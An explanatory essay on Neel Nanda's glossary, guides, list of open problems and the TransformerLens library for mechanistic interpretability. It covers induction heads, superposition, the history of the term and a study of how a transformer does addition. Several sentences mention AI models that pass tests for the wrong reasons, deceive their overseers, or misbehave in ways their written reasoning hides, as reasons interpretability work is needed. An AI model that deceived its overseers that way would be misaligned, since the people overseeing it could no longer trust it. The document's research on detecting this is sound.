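# Neel Nanda's Glossary, Guides and Open-Problem Lists for Mechanistic Interpretability

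## Mechanistic interpretability in 2022 and what newcomers lacked

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to reverse-engineer a network's weights and internal activations into algorithms that a person can follow. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network does its task well, but nobody specifies the procedure those weights encode, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Many people came to the field from AI safety. They fear that a capable system could pass its tests for the wrong reasons, and they want to check by looking inside it.

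In 2022 Neel Nanda, who had co-authored some of the first mechanistic interpretability papers on language models, began writing for people who wanted to enter the field. Nanda published a long glossary, guides for beginners and a list of about 200 open problems, wrote a software library now named TransformerLens, and took on new researchers through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs them with mentors. Whether these works gave the field its short name, "mech interp", its shared vocabulary and a way in for outsiders depends first on what outsiders lacked before.

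### How a transformer language model works

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five.

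The model first looks up a vector for each token and adds information about its position. The result is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another.

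Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers has two parts. The first is a set of 12 attention heads, which move information only from earlier positions to later ones. The second is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It maps the stream onto 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and maps the result back.

An attention head does two jobs that one can study apart. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the position that receives information and a key $W_K x_j$ at each position that might supply it. The dot product of query and key is a relevance score, and a normalising step turns the scores into positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds

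$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle where information comes from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what the head copies once it attends there.

Because of this split, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in one-layer models. The present word ("in" or "at") affects only how strongly the head attends back to "keep", not what it copies from there.

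After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of the stream, and the stream is a sum, so a researcher can split the score of a predicted token into the direct contributions of individual heads and neurons.

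The matrices are weights, which the network learns in training and which then stay the same for every input. The stream vectors, attention weights and neuron values are activations, which the network computes anew for each text. The weights are like a program's code, and the activations are like the values of its variables during one run.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda calls the idea "fuzzy and non-rigorous" and explains it mainly by examples. A circuit is the part of a network that computes features or outputs from earlier features.

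Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes interference between them. This interference can do little harm when features are rare. If two unrelated features each occur in 1% of inputs and are represented by opposite ends of the same direction, they both occur, and so interfere, in only 0.01% of inputs.

To find out which parts of a model matter, researchers intervene on it as it runs. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, and measure how much performance drops. Zeroing an activation can break behaviour unrelated to what it encodes. If the activation always lies between 100 and 102, for example, later layers may depend on it as a constant. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation from one run with the same activation from another. They might run the model on "The Colosseum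 is in", insert one activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and measure how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. A large shift means that the activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

### One circuit: the induction head

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A turns up again. B is now a good guess for the next token. If a story has mentioned "James Bond" and the current word is "James", then "Bond" is a better bet than "Cameron". A table of which words usually follow which cannot supply this, because the rule has to work for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Transformers do it with two attention heads in different layers:

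1. In the earlier layer, a "previous token" head at the position of B attends one step back and copies the identity of the token there. The stream at B now holds "the token before this one is A" as well as "this token is B".
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second A that matches any position whose preceding token was A. The key at B includes what the first head added, so the two match, and the head attends from the second A to B.
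3. The induction head copies the identity of B into the stream at the second A, in a form that raises the logit for B.

One layer is not enough because, before any head has acted, the residual stream at B contains no information about the neighbouring token for the query to match.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. To test it, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also examined the weights. A matrix that matches a token with itself, or copies it, should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads scored near the positive extreme for both matching and copying. They did not think the eigenvalue measure was perfect, but the random-token test does not depend on it.

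The finding mattered because it carried over to bigger models. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda said that the circuit occurs in every transformer the researchers had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion). It is less clear how much the circuit explains. In his glossary, Nanda counts it as an end-to-end circuit, one that runs from the model's input to its output. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a stricter standard under which the circuit is only one component of an explanation. A full explanation would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B. The three steps above cover most of this in a two-layer toy model, but much more would need explaining in a large model, where many other components feed the same logits.

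### Where the name came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, and it first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers on the inner workings of image-recognition networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that interpretability then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and that researchers had begun to doubt their reliability. Olah wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from this work. The Circuits articles tried to show, from a network's weights, how a neuron's response arises from those of earlier neurons.

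Olah and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Their December 2021 paper, Elhage et al., contains what Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program, the unreadable binary that a computer executes, back into source code. They acknowledged that little of this had yet been done for language models. Their paper covered models of at most two layers and left out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

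Nanda worked with Olah on language model interpretability at Anthropic, where he co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and the 2022 follow-up paper on induction heads in larger models. He had left by mid-October 2022, according to *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. He then did independent research, in which he reverse-engineered a small network trained on modular addition, and wrote most of his material for newcomers. After that he joined DeepMind's language model interpretability team, and he later led Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability.

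### What a newcomer found in 2022

Nanda said he wrote the glossary because the field's jargon was "often scattered across various papers" that were mostly well written but not meant as introductions. The details support this, though he had an interest in describing a gap that his own work filled. The 2021 paper uses "QK circuit" for the whole path from tokens to attention scores, whereas Nanda uses it for the inner matrix alone and warns readers about the difference. The paper multiplies matrices from the left, while the code multiplies them from the right. People used "causal tracing" and "activation patching" interchangeably, although the first can also mean one particular version of the second. Even "neuron" means something slightly different in a transformer than in an image network.

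The papers were also hard to read. Nanda's spoken walkthrough of the 2021 paper lasted three hours. In the October 2022 reading list *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, Nanda advises beginners to skip that paper's eigenvalues and tensor products because they give the least benefit for the effort. Anthropic had tried to help by including a notation appendix in the paper and releasing a set of YouTube videos with it. These explained one paper at a time, so beginners still had to work out how the papers fitted together.

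Little software was available. Anthropic's researchers wrote their own, including a linear-algebra library with a bug that later forced them to correct a figure in the 2021 paper. Outsiders could download GPT-2, but its code packs the query, key and value weights of all the heads in a layer into one enormous matrix, which suits fast computation but makes it harder to examine a single head ("it's horrifying", in Nanda's words). One public library applied the "logit lens", which reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer, and a notebook demonstrated causal tracing, but each served only one technique. OpenAI's Microscope let people browse neurons, but only in image models. The only codebase on Nanda's reading list was his own EasyTransformer, which he was still writing.

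Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic work circulated on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. A student who searched conference proceedings would have missed much of it.

Academic researchers in natural language processing had published on the insides of language models since about 2016. They had held a dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and the main computational-linguistics conference had a track for such work from 2020. Like the younger mechanistic interpretability community, they studied attention heads and individual neurons, sometimes with causal interventions. Newcomers lacked a guide to the younger community's work, and the guide they were about to get would give the older literature only a marginal place. Nanda's reading list puts surveys of academic interpretability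 in its lowest priority group. He admits there to being "pretty meh" about most of that field, though he recommends a skim as a check on his own possible arrogance.

Nanda and Smith also wrote, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, that people found AI research intimidating and "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". They gave no survey or count, so this is best taken as their impression from meeting many would-be researchers.

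Nanda, in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the index of his posts on the subject, gives dates for the guides and the glossary. Together with the other works they fall within a few months:

- **By October 2022:** EasyTransformer, the software library. The reading list of 18 October mentions it as work in progress, and Nanda later renamed it TransformerLens.
- **24 October 2022:** the "Barebones" guide to prerequisites, with Jess Smith.
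- **21 December 2022:** the glossary.
- **25 December 2022:** "Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability", a fuller guide for beginners.
- **From 28 December 2022:** "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a sequence of posts.
- **About the winter of 2022–23:** mentoring through MATS. StefanHex, a member of the programme's Winter 2022 cohort, wrote a tutorial that uses Nanda's library to get beginners doing practical research on transformer circuits in a weekend.

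## The glossary and the spread of the name "mech interp"

Nanda published the glossary on 21 December 2022. It is about 200,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short book, and is organized as a nested outline. It starts with features, circuits and superposition, then covers linear algebra and the basics of machine learning. Later parts describe particular circuits that researchers had found in language models and the techniques they used to find them.

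Nanda meant the glossary to be both a reference for people who met an unfamiliar term in a paper and a map of the field for newcomers, who could read it from the top. He also wanted to reduce the field's "research debt", the burden that builds up when nobody goes back to explain ideas properly. The glossary is much longer than its definitions alone because it also includes intuitions, warnings and digressions, which Nanda tells readers to skim when they get bored.

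### What an entry contains

The entry on logit difference is typical. Logit difference is a way of scoring how well a model does a task. For the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The logit for "Mary" means little by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one token's value is subtracted from another's:

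$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

The score is therefore easy to split among heads and neurons, as logits are, and it stays close to the log probabilities that training optimises. It also leaves out the computation the model uses to determine that a name should come next. Nanda warns that a model may favour "Rome" over "Paris" whatever the prompt, simply because "Rome" is the more common word. He suggests averaging the scores from two prompts, using Paris minus Rome for the Eiffel Tower and Rome minus Paris for the Colosseum. The bias has opposite signs in the two scores, so it cancels out.

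Other entries carry similar warnings. Replacing an activation with its average is a gentler ablation than setting it to zero, but if the activation always lies on a circle, the average is the centre, which the model never produces. Nanda gives a formula for the "composition score", a measure of how strongly one head feeds into another, but says he isn't confident it works well. It had worked for induction heads in toy models and mostly failed on a more complicated circuit in GPT-2 Small.

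That circuit has its own long entry. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had worked out how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about the bag with "Mary". Some heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and others carry this information to the end of the sentence. A last group, the "name movers", attend to all names by default and copy what they find. The information about the repeated name stops them from attending to "John", so they copy "Mary". The circuit contains 26 heads, including a few backup heads that take over when a researcher ablates a main name mover and a few others that push towards the wrong answer.

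Nanda treats this work much as a reviewer would. He corrects a diagram in which two kinds of head seem to feed into each other. He notes that the interventions show that some feature suppresses attention to "John" but not what the feature is. He largely accepts the complaint that the researchers picked the task because it was easy to interpret. The task follows a logical rule, templates can supply any number of test sentences, and there are exactly two answers to compare. He responds that it wasn't obvious to him beforehand that even this task could be interpreted.

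A beginner who learned the field this way would learn the doubts within it along with its vocabulary, and few textbooks teach both. However, the beginner would also see the field through one researcher's taste. Nanda usually flags an opinion as his own, but a newcomer has nothing to check it against.

### Superposition, and two terms that Nanda coined

In the entry on superposition, Nanda explains that when a model has more features than dimensions, the feature directions cannot be linearly independent. There are then infinitely many ways to write any activation as a combination of those directions, so the activation alone does not determine which features are present. Some superposition is nearly unavoidable in GPT-2 Small, where the identities of about 50,000 tokens have to fit into a 768-dimensional residual stream.

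Nanda explains why this can still work using the pair of rare features at opposite ends of one direction, an example from Anthropic's 2022 work on toy models. The features have non-negative strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the model stores only $h = x_1 - x_2$. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, can recover both strengths, with $\text{ReLU}(h)$ giving $x_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ giving $x_2$. This works perfectly as long as at most one feature is present. If both are present at equal strength, $h$ is zero and neither feature is detected.

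If two features occur independently, each with probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-p)$ and both with probability $p^2$. At $p = 1\%$, the shared direction is useful on about 2% of inputs and the features collide on 0.01%, a ratio of nearly 200 to one. At $p = 50\%$, the ratio is two to one. Features that tend to occur together collide more often, and Nanda adds that models tend to give them directions closer to right angles. He calls it "extremely unclear" whether the geometry of toy models carries over to real ones, though he guesses that these opposed pairs are the part most likely to.

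He then divides superposition into two kinds and says he invented both names. "Bottleneck" superposition occurs in places such as the residual stream, which the model writes to and reads from only through linear maps. The model is just storing features there, and the only problem is that reading one feature can pick up a little of another. "Neuron" superposition occurs where the non-linear function acts, when $n$ neurons do calculations for more than $n$ features. A neuron used for several features responds to their combined input, so a change in one disturbs the others in ways that are hard to predict. Nanda suspected that this was harder for a model to handle, but wrote that he had no idea whether it was.

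The distinction seems to have lasted better than the names. LessWrong's index of interpretability posts, *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, includes a long post from January 2024 titled "Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition". The title matches the phrase Nanda used to explain neuron superposition, not his name for it. One title is weak evidence of how the whole field uses these terms. Still, "computational" and "representational" superposition are easier for outsiders to understand, because the terms describe what the model is doing and don't require knowing what counts as a bottleneck.

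### Who shortened the name

In the entry for the field, Nanda lists "MI/mech int/mech interp/mechanistic interpretability" as equivalents and recommends none of them. He marked his superposition terms as inventions but not these abbreviations, so most likely he was recording ones that people around him already used.

An older example supports this. Olah's essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, published on 27 June 2022, almost six months before the glossary, spells out the name in full but has "mech-interp" in its web address. Olah thanks Nanda, among others, for the conversations behind the essay, so the shorthand may have started as office talk at Anthropic, though the address doesn't show who used it first.

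The abbreviation "MI" was also in use, though it is harder to date. A commenter on *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a post published by the AI safety company Conjecture on 16 November 2022, wrote "mechanistic interpretability (MI)", as if some readers might not know the abbreviation. The comment may be later than the post.

Nanda continued to use both "MI" and "mech interp" after December. Most post titles in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* begin "200 COP in MI", but his introduction to a talk on the same material, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, refers to "the research field of mech interp". By late 2023, other people on the AI safety forums were using "mech interp" without explaining it. The survey *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* says, with low confidence, that mech interp "probably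 has its share of people by now", and a participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses "mech interp pessimism".

"Mech interp" then became established. The researcher Lee Sharkey used it in the title *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* and applied it to work going back to about 2012, eight years before Olah coined the full name. Wikipedia's article on the field gives "Mech Interp" and "MI" as the usual short forms. "Mech int" caught on less, although Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a 2024 tweet that uses "mech-int". Writers for a wider public tend to keep the full name, as MIT Technology Review (2026) did when it put mechanistic interpretability on its January list of ten breakthrough technologies.

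Nanda did not invent "mech interp", but he probably helped to popularise it, since many newcomers first met the field through his glossary and talks. However, nobody has counted uses over time, and the people who wrote "mech interp" on forums in 2023 were also reading many other authors. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the spread of the full name to Anthropic's series of papers on transformer circuits, whose writers used it heavily until it became mainstream.

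### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the name spread, people began to disagree about what it covered. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from academic work on language, found four meanings in use by 2024:

- In the narrow technical sense, the research has to uncover causal mechanisms inside the network that lead from input to output.
- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's weights or activations counts.
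- In the narrow cultural sense, the label covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A computational linguist might train a probe, a simple classifier meant to predict a property such as grammatical number from a model's activations. This work is mechanistic in both broad senses. If the linguist then alters the activations and shows how the model uses that property to choose its verbs, there is a good case that the work is also mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. It still doesn't qualify in the narrow cultural sense, because Saphra and Wiegreffe base that classification on how a paper's lead authors entered the field.

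They attribute the confusion to the field's move from images to language. Circuit analysis was distinct from the saliency maps used in image research, but in language research it continued work academics were already doing, often without the newcomers realizing it. The contrast with saliency maps also faded as mechanistic researchers, including Nanda, later adopted gradient-based attribution, a family of methods that includes many saliency maps.

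When the newcomers began publishing at conferences in 2023, academics complained in public. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote that one paper on controlling language models had ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The earlier work mattered for more than credit. Researchers had already learned that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a successful probe proved little without a proper baseline. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting activations into features, inherit many of the same weaknesses and need the same causal checks.

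Many of the academics took up the label anyway, because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders wanted to pay for it. Wiegreffe (2024) presented a timeline of the two communities at BlackboxNLP. The blog post *What is mechanistic interpretability* retells the history for a general audience and concludes that the term signals which community a researcher belongs to.

### The case against the glossary

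Saphra and Wiegreffe use the glossary as evidence that the label had come to mark a culture. They write that Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and said instead that the field "feels distinct", in its culture and research taste among other things. This is only partly fair, because near the top of the glossary Nanda does define the field technically, as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". The remark about feeling comes from a later section, where he relies on it, rather than on that definition, to separate mechanistic interpretability from other work on model internals. He grants there that the field is arguably a subfield of such work and that the border is fuzzy.

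They also object to how Nanda sorts techniques. He places activation patching among the mechanistic techniques and says that it came from the ROME paper, a 2022 study of where GPT models store facts. He lists ROME itself, the paper's method for overwriting a stored fact, under "Non-MI Techniques". This split is defensible, since patching helps to explain a model and overwriting a fact changes it. His placement of probing in the same non-mechanistic list is harder to defend, because mechanistic researchers were soon using linear probes routinely.

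The complaint about credit is the strongest. The glossary traces activation patching to the ROME paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020, two years earlier. Nanda lists activation patching among the core techniques, where he claimed the most expertise, and it is one of the two he recommends first to readers who feel overwhelmed. He calls himself biased in the section on the wider field and expects errors in the section on non-mechanistic techniques, but neither warning covers activation patching.

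Saphra and Wiegreffe add that popular guides often start their coverage of the literature on language models in 2021 or 2022. Their examples include a 2023 podcast interview with Nanda and a 2024 piece by him, but not the glossary. In the glossary, he links to older surveys, including one on research into BERT, a 2018 language model, but he gives that whole line of research a single short entry.

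At a BlackboxNLP panel in December 2023, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers were still not submitting to the specialised language venues, although they now published at general machine learning conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that those venues' restrictions on preprints had put people off, and that the organisers have since dropped them. Nanda's concession did not address who invented patching. He made a more practical reply in 2024, when he helped to organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference. His co-organisers included Atticus Geiger, whose 2020 work the glossary had missed. Nanda also gave Saphra and Wiegreffe feedback on their paper.

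### How researchers define the term now

The older definition remained in use for a while. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) still described the goal as full reverse engineering and tied it to safety. They also considered the existing introductions scattered, including Nanda's, although he had set out to fix that problem.

Definitions of the field had shifted by 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include Nanda, defines the field by its purpose, which is to understand the mechanisms behind a network's abilities well enough to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained their team's turn away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that the field had no consensus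 on a definition and offered one they found useful, in which work is "mechanistic" if it concerns a model's internals and "interpretability" if it helps to explain the model's behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability is work that does both. This is close to the broad technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe had described a year earlier, and it would include probes, which Nanda had once categorised separately.

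The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* calls the wider usage reasonable and reports that people now say "ambitious mech interp" for the original project. One commenter thought it perverse to apply "mech interp" to linear probes, which need not reveal any mechanism, and asked whether people really did so. Someone replied that they did and linked to the posters from the 2026 ICML workshop.

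Anthropic, whose researchers had made the full name mainstream, has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically focused on fully understanding a network's mechanisms. It now prioritises research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not reveal.

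The shift in meaning can mislead readers of the early texts. A writer who claimed in 2022 that mech interp would catch a deceptive model probably meant that researchers would reverse-engineer the computation behind the deception. Today the same claim could mean that they would train a probe to detect it, which is much easier, but they would learn much less about how the model works.

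## The 200 open problems and the TransformerLens library

A week after publishing the glossary, Nanda began posting research problems for its readers to try. He thought the field had far more tractable questions than people to answer them, and that newcomers learned more by attempting one than by reading further. Many of the problems concern models small enough to study in an online notebook, and TransformerLens provided the code for inspecting their internals.

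### How the list works

After an introduction, Nanda wrote a post on each of nine categories of problems: toy language models, circuits in real language models, algorithmic tasks, superposition, training dynamics, techniques and tools, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. Each post explains why the area matters, then gives tips, resources and the problems themselves. Nanda advises beginners to check whether a smaller model can do the same task before they analyse a larger one. He also suggests looking for inputs on which the model fails, because it is easy to invent an elaborate explanation for a simple behaviour.

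Nanda rated every problem for difficulty and starred those he found exciting:

| Rating | Nanda's estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks for a beginner with some preparation | Work out how a small model picks the larger of two integers |
| B | Open to beginners, but probably several weeks or more | Find how a language model continues "Katy Johnson <" with "katy_johnson" |
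| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps a two- to three-month internship | Explain how GPT models recall phone numbers they have memorised |
| D | Ambitious and only roughly sketched | Test whether models improve smoothly with scale because many tiny jumps average out |

He called the ratings very rough guesses, and many problems have a range such as B–C.

Jay Bailey, a reader, put the problems into the public *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, and another reader, Kunvar, made a searchable Coda version. The Coda version has 339 entries, in categories ranging from 18 on image models to 63 on learned features. That is more than the 200 in Nanda's title, but some entries are successive steps of one project, such as the ten on tools for comparing two models.

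The "concrete" problems could also be too vague for a beginner. One reader loaded a one-layer model to try the first problem, reverse-engineering a single neuron, but told Nanda they felt lost because they had no measure of success. Nanda suggested browsing Neuroscope, his website of the texts that most activate each neuron, until they found a task that the model did reliably. The beginner still had to find a measurable question, which is often the hard part of research.

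### Five-digit addition

A more precise problem, rated B, is to explain why a small transformer learning to add two five-digit numbers shows a sudden drop in error at a different time for each digit of the answer. Nanda had noticed this pattern while studying grokking, in which a small model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones.

At a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, Quirke (2023) proposed an answer in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*. Quirke suggested that the model learns a few small tasks separately: adding the two digits in a column while ignoring carries, detecting columns that produce a carry, and detecting columns that sum to exactly nine, which pass on any carry they receive. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to ten or more and 10 sum to nine. A column therefore needs a carry produced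 by the neighbouring column about 45% of the time, and one passed on by a neighbouring column that sums to nine about 10% × 45% = 4.5% of the time. Quirke expected the model to learn plain addition first, because it is simple and gives the right digit about half the time on its own. The draft was only a hypothesis, because Quirke lacked the time and the experience with TransformerLens to run any of the experiments it proposed.

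The experiments followed in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024), published at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add numbers. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model could not have reached a low error by memorising answers. People add from the units upwards, but the model has to write the highest digit first, before it has worked out any lower ones.

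Quirke and Barez found that it calculates each digit separately. Write $s_i$ for the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counting the units as column 0. For the thousands digit, the model computes

$$a_3 = (s_3 + c) \bmod 10,$$

where $c = 1$ if $s_2 \geq 10$, or if $s_2 = 9$ and $s_1 \geq 10$, and $c = 0$ otherwise. Each head handles one column. The first reports whether column 1 produces a carry, the second whether column 2 produces a carry, sums to nine or does neither, and the third gives the basic sum in column 3. That makes 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez believe the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, though they did not test this. They did test the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. On questions without carries, ablating the third head raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08,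 as one would expect if those heads deal with carries.

The rule looks only two columns down, so it should fail when a carry has to travel further. For 45 + 55, the tens sum to nine and the units carry, and the model correctly puts a 1 in the hundreds. For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens both sum to nine. To calculate the thousands digit, the model checks whether the tens carry, finds a nine, and writes 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it, even though they had added extra sums of this kind to the training data. Reverse engineering is supposed to help find faults like this. A small random test could easily miss it, because with random digits the thousands digit depends on a carry passing through two columns in only about one question in 220.

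The paper answers only part of Nanda's question. The digits improve at different times because the model computes them in separate streams, and the units come first because they never need a carry. It is less clear why each improvement is so abrupt. The model also learns the highest digits by a better method that Quirke and Barez did not work out. They trained the model on fresh examples throughout, whereas the one that had shown grokking was trained on only 700 examples.

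A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024), trained models with two or three layers and gave them more examples of the long carries they got wrong. Most then exceeded 99.999% accuracy on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Across 46 models, the accurate ones shared the same basic circuit.

How much credit the list deserves is unclear. Quirke's draft starts from Nanda's grokking post and paper, and the ICLR paper cites both but not the list. Quirke and Barez also thank the hackathon's organiser. The problem on the list came from the same grokking work, so Nanda clearly supplied the question, but Quirke may have found it without the list.

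### Counting finished problems

About 19 of the first 98 problems in the spreadsheet have an entry in the column for existing work. Eleven of these are among the 33 problems on algorithmic tasks, and none are among the 23 on toy language models. Nanda had written that he was less excited about algorithmic tasks than about some other categories. Beginners may have preferred algorithmic tasks because the right answer is known in advance, which makes it easier to tell when a project is finished.

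These numbers don't measure what share of the problems has been solved. Some entries list work that doesn't fully solve the problem. One contributor calls a project on modular subtraction a partial solution, and the addition study also appears beside a question about how larger language models add, which a study of a one-layer model trained only on addition cannot settle. The list also omits relevant work. For example, the row on reverse-engineering Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, is blank, although Nanda published work on that model. Readers reported their own projects, and few would have bothered to record a failure. An entry also doesn't show that the list prompted the work, as the addition study illustrates.

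### Do toy models tell us about large ones?

In the list, Nanda raised the objection that work on tiny networks may reveal little about the large models that worry safety researchers, and he called it "pretty valid". His main reply was that some circuits, such as induction heads, recur in models of every size, and that knowing about induction heads helped researchers work out the circuit that chooses between the names John and Mary. He also argued that small models are good for testing methods. When researchers already know the correct algorithm for a task, they can check whether a technique recovers what the model does.

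The second argument holds up better than the first. Induction heads are an unusually favourable case, and Nanda did not expect the trigonometric method he had found for modular addition to turn up elsewhere. The addition studies also give reason for caution, because someone who assumed that the one-layer rule applied to deeper models would have predicted errors that most of the two- and three-layer models do not make. Quirke's smaller tasks were useful for describing what any model must do to add, but how a model combined them depended on its size and training. Nanda guessed that enough would carry over to justify a good deal of work, provided researchers checked each time.

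### An experiment with TransformerLens

To study the John and Mary circuit with the library, a researcher loads GPT-2 Small by name and passes the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" to a function called `run_with_cache`. The function returns the model's logits and a cache of its internal activations, each stored under a name. For example, the residual stream entering the first layer is `blocks.0.hook_in`. The researcher takes the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" as the score, then uses the cache to split it into contributions from individual heads, with one of the largest coming from a name mover.

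To see what happens without this head, the researcher writes a hook, a short function that TransformerLens calls at a chosen point while the model runs. A hook receives the activation at that point and can replace it. This one sets the name mover's output to zero. The researcher then runs the prompt again with `run_with_hooks` and measures the new score.

The score falls by less than the name mover had been contributing, because a backup head in a later layer starts to do the same job. Let $d_k$ be the ablated head's direct contribution to the score, and let $d_h$ and $d'_h$ be the contributions of a later component before and after the ablation. Ignoring the final rescaling step, the measured drop is

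$$D - D' = d_k - \sum_{h\ \text{later}} (d'_h - d_h).$$

If the name mover contributes 2 and the backups increase their contributions by 1.5, the score drops by only 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the score would think the head is a quarter as important as it is. If the backups made up the whole difference, the head would appear to do nothing. Saving the activations from the second run as well and comparing every head before and after makes the backups easy to spot.

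Nanda turned this difficulty into an A-rated problem, which is to find other cases where ablation misleads, starting with these backup heads. Related problems are to find out whether earlier heads in the circuit also have backups, and whether dropout causes backups to form. Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training, so a model trained with it might benefit from having backups. GPT-Neo is a useful comparison because it is similar in size but was trained without dropout. The spreadsheet links to a document on the earlier heads but to nothing on dropout.

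### Keeping the library up to date

Nanda says in the TransformerLens documentation that he wrote the library out of frustration with the public tools he found after leaving Anthropic. He based its core features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool.

Nanda designed TransformerLens to use one transformer implementation for every model, so a researcher could write an analysis for GPT-2 and run it on another model with few changes. But somebody had to rewrite each new type of model to fit, and any discrepancy from the original could introduce a bug. At worst, a researcher would be studying a slightly different model from the one everyone else was using.

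This became harder as new models multiplied. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as primary maintainer in April 2024 and, with other contributors, cleared a backlog of about 30 proposed changes in the first month. Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* lists missing models as one of users' most common complaints. The first 2.0 releases date from June 2024, according to the download site piwheels. Meyer's budget was small for a tool that so much research depended on. A 2025 appeal on the funding site Manifund sought $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for an assistant. According to the appeal, $30,000 would keep the project going for the rest of the year.

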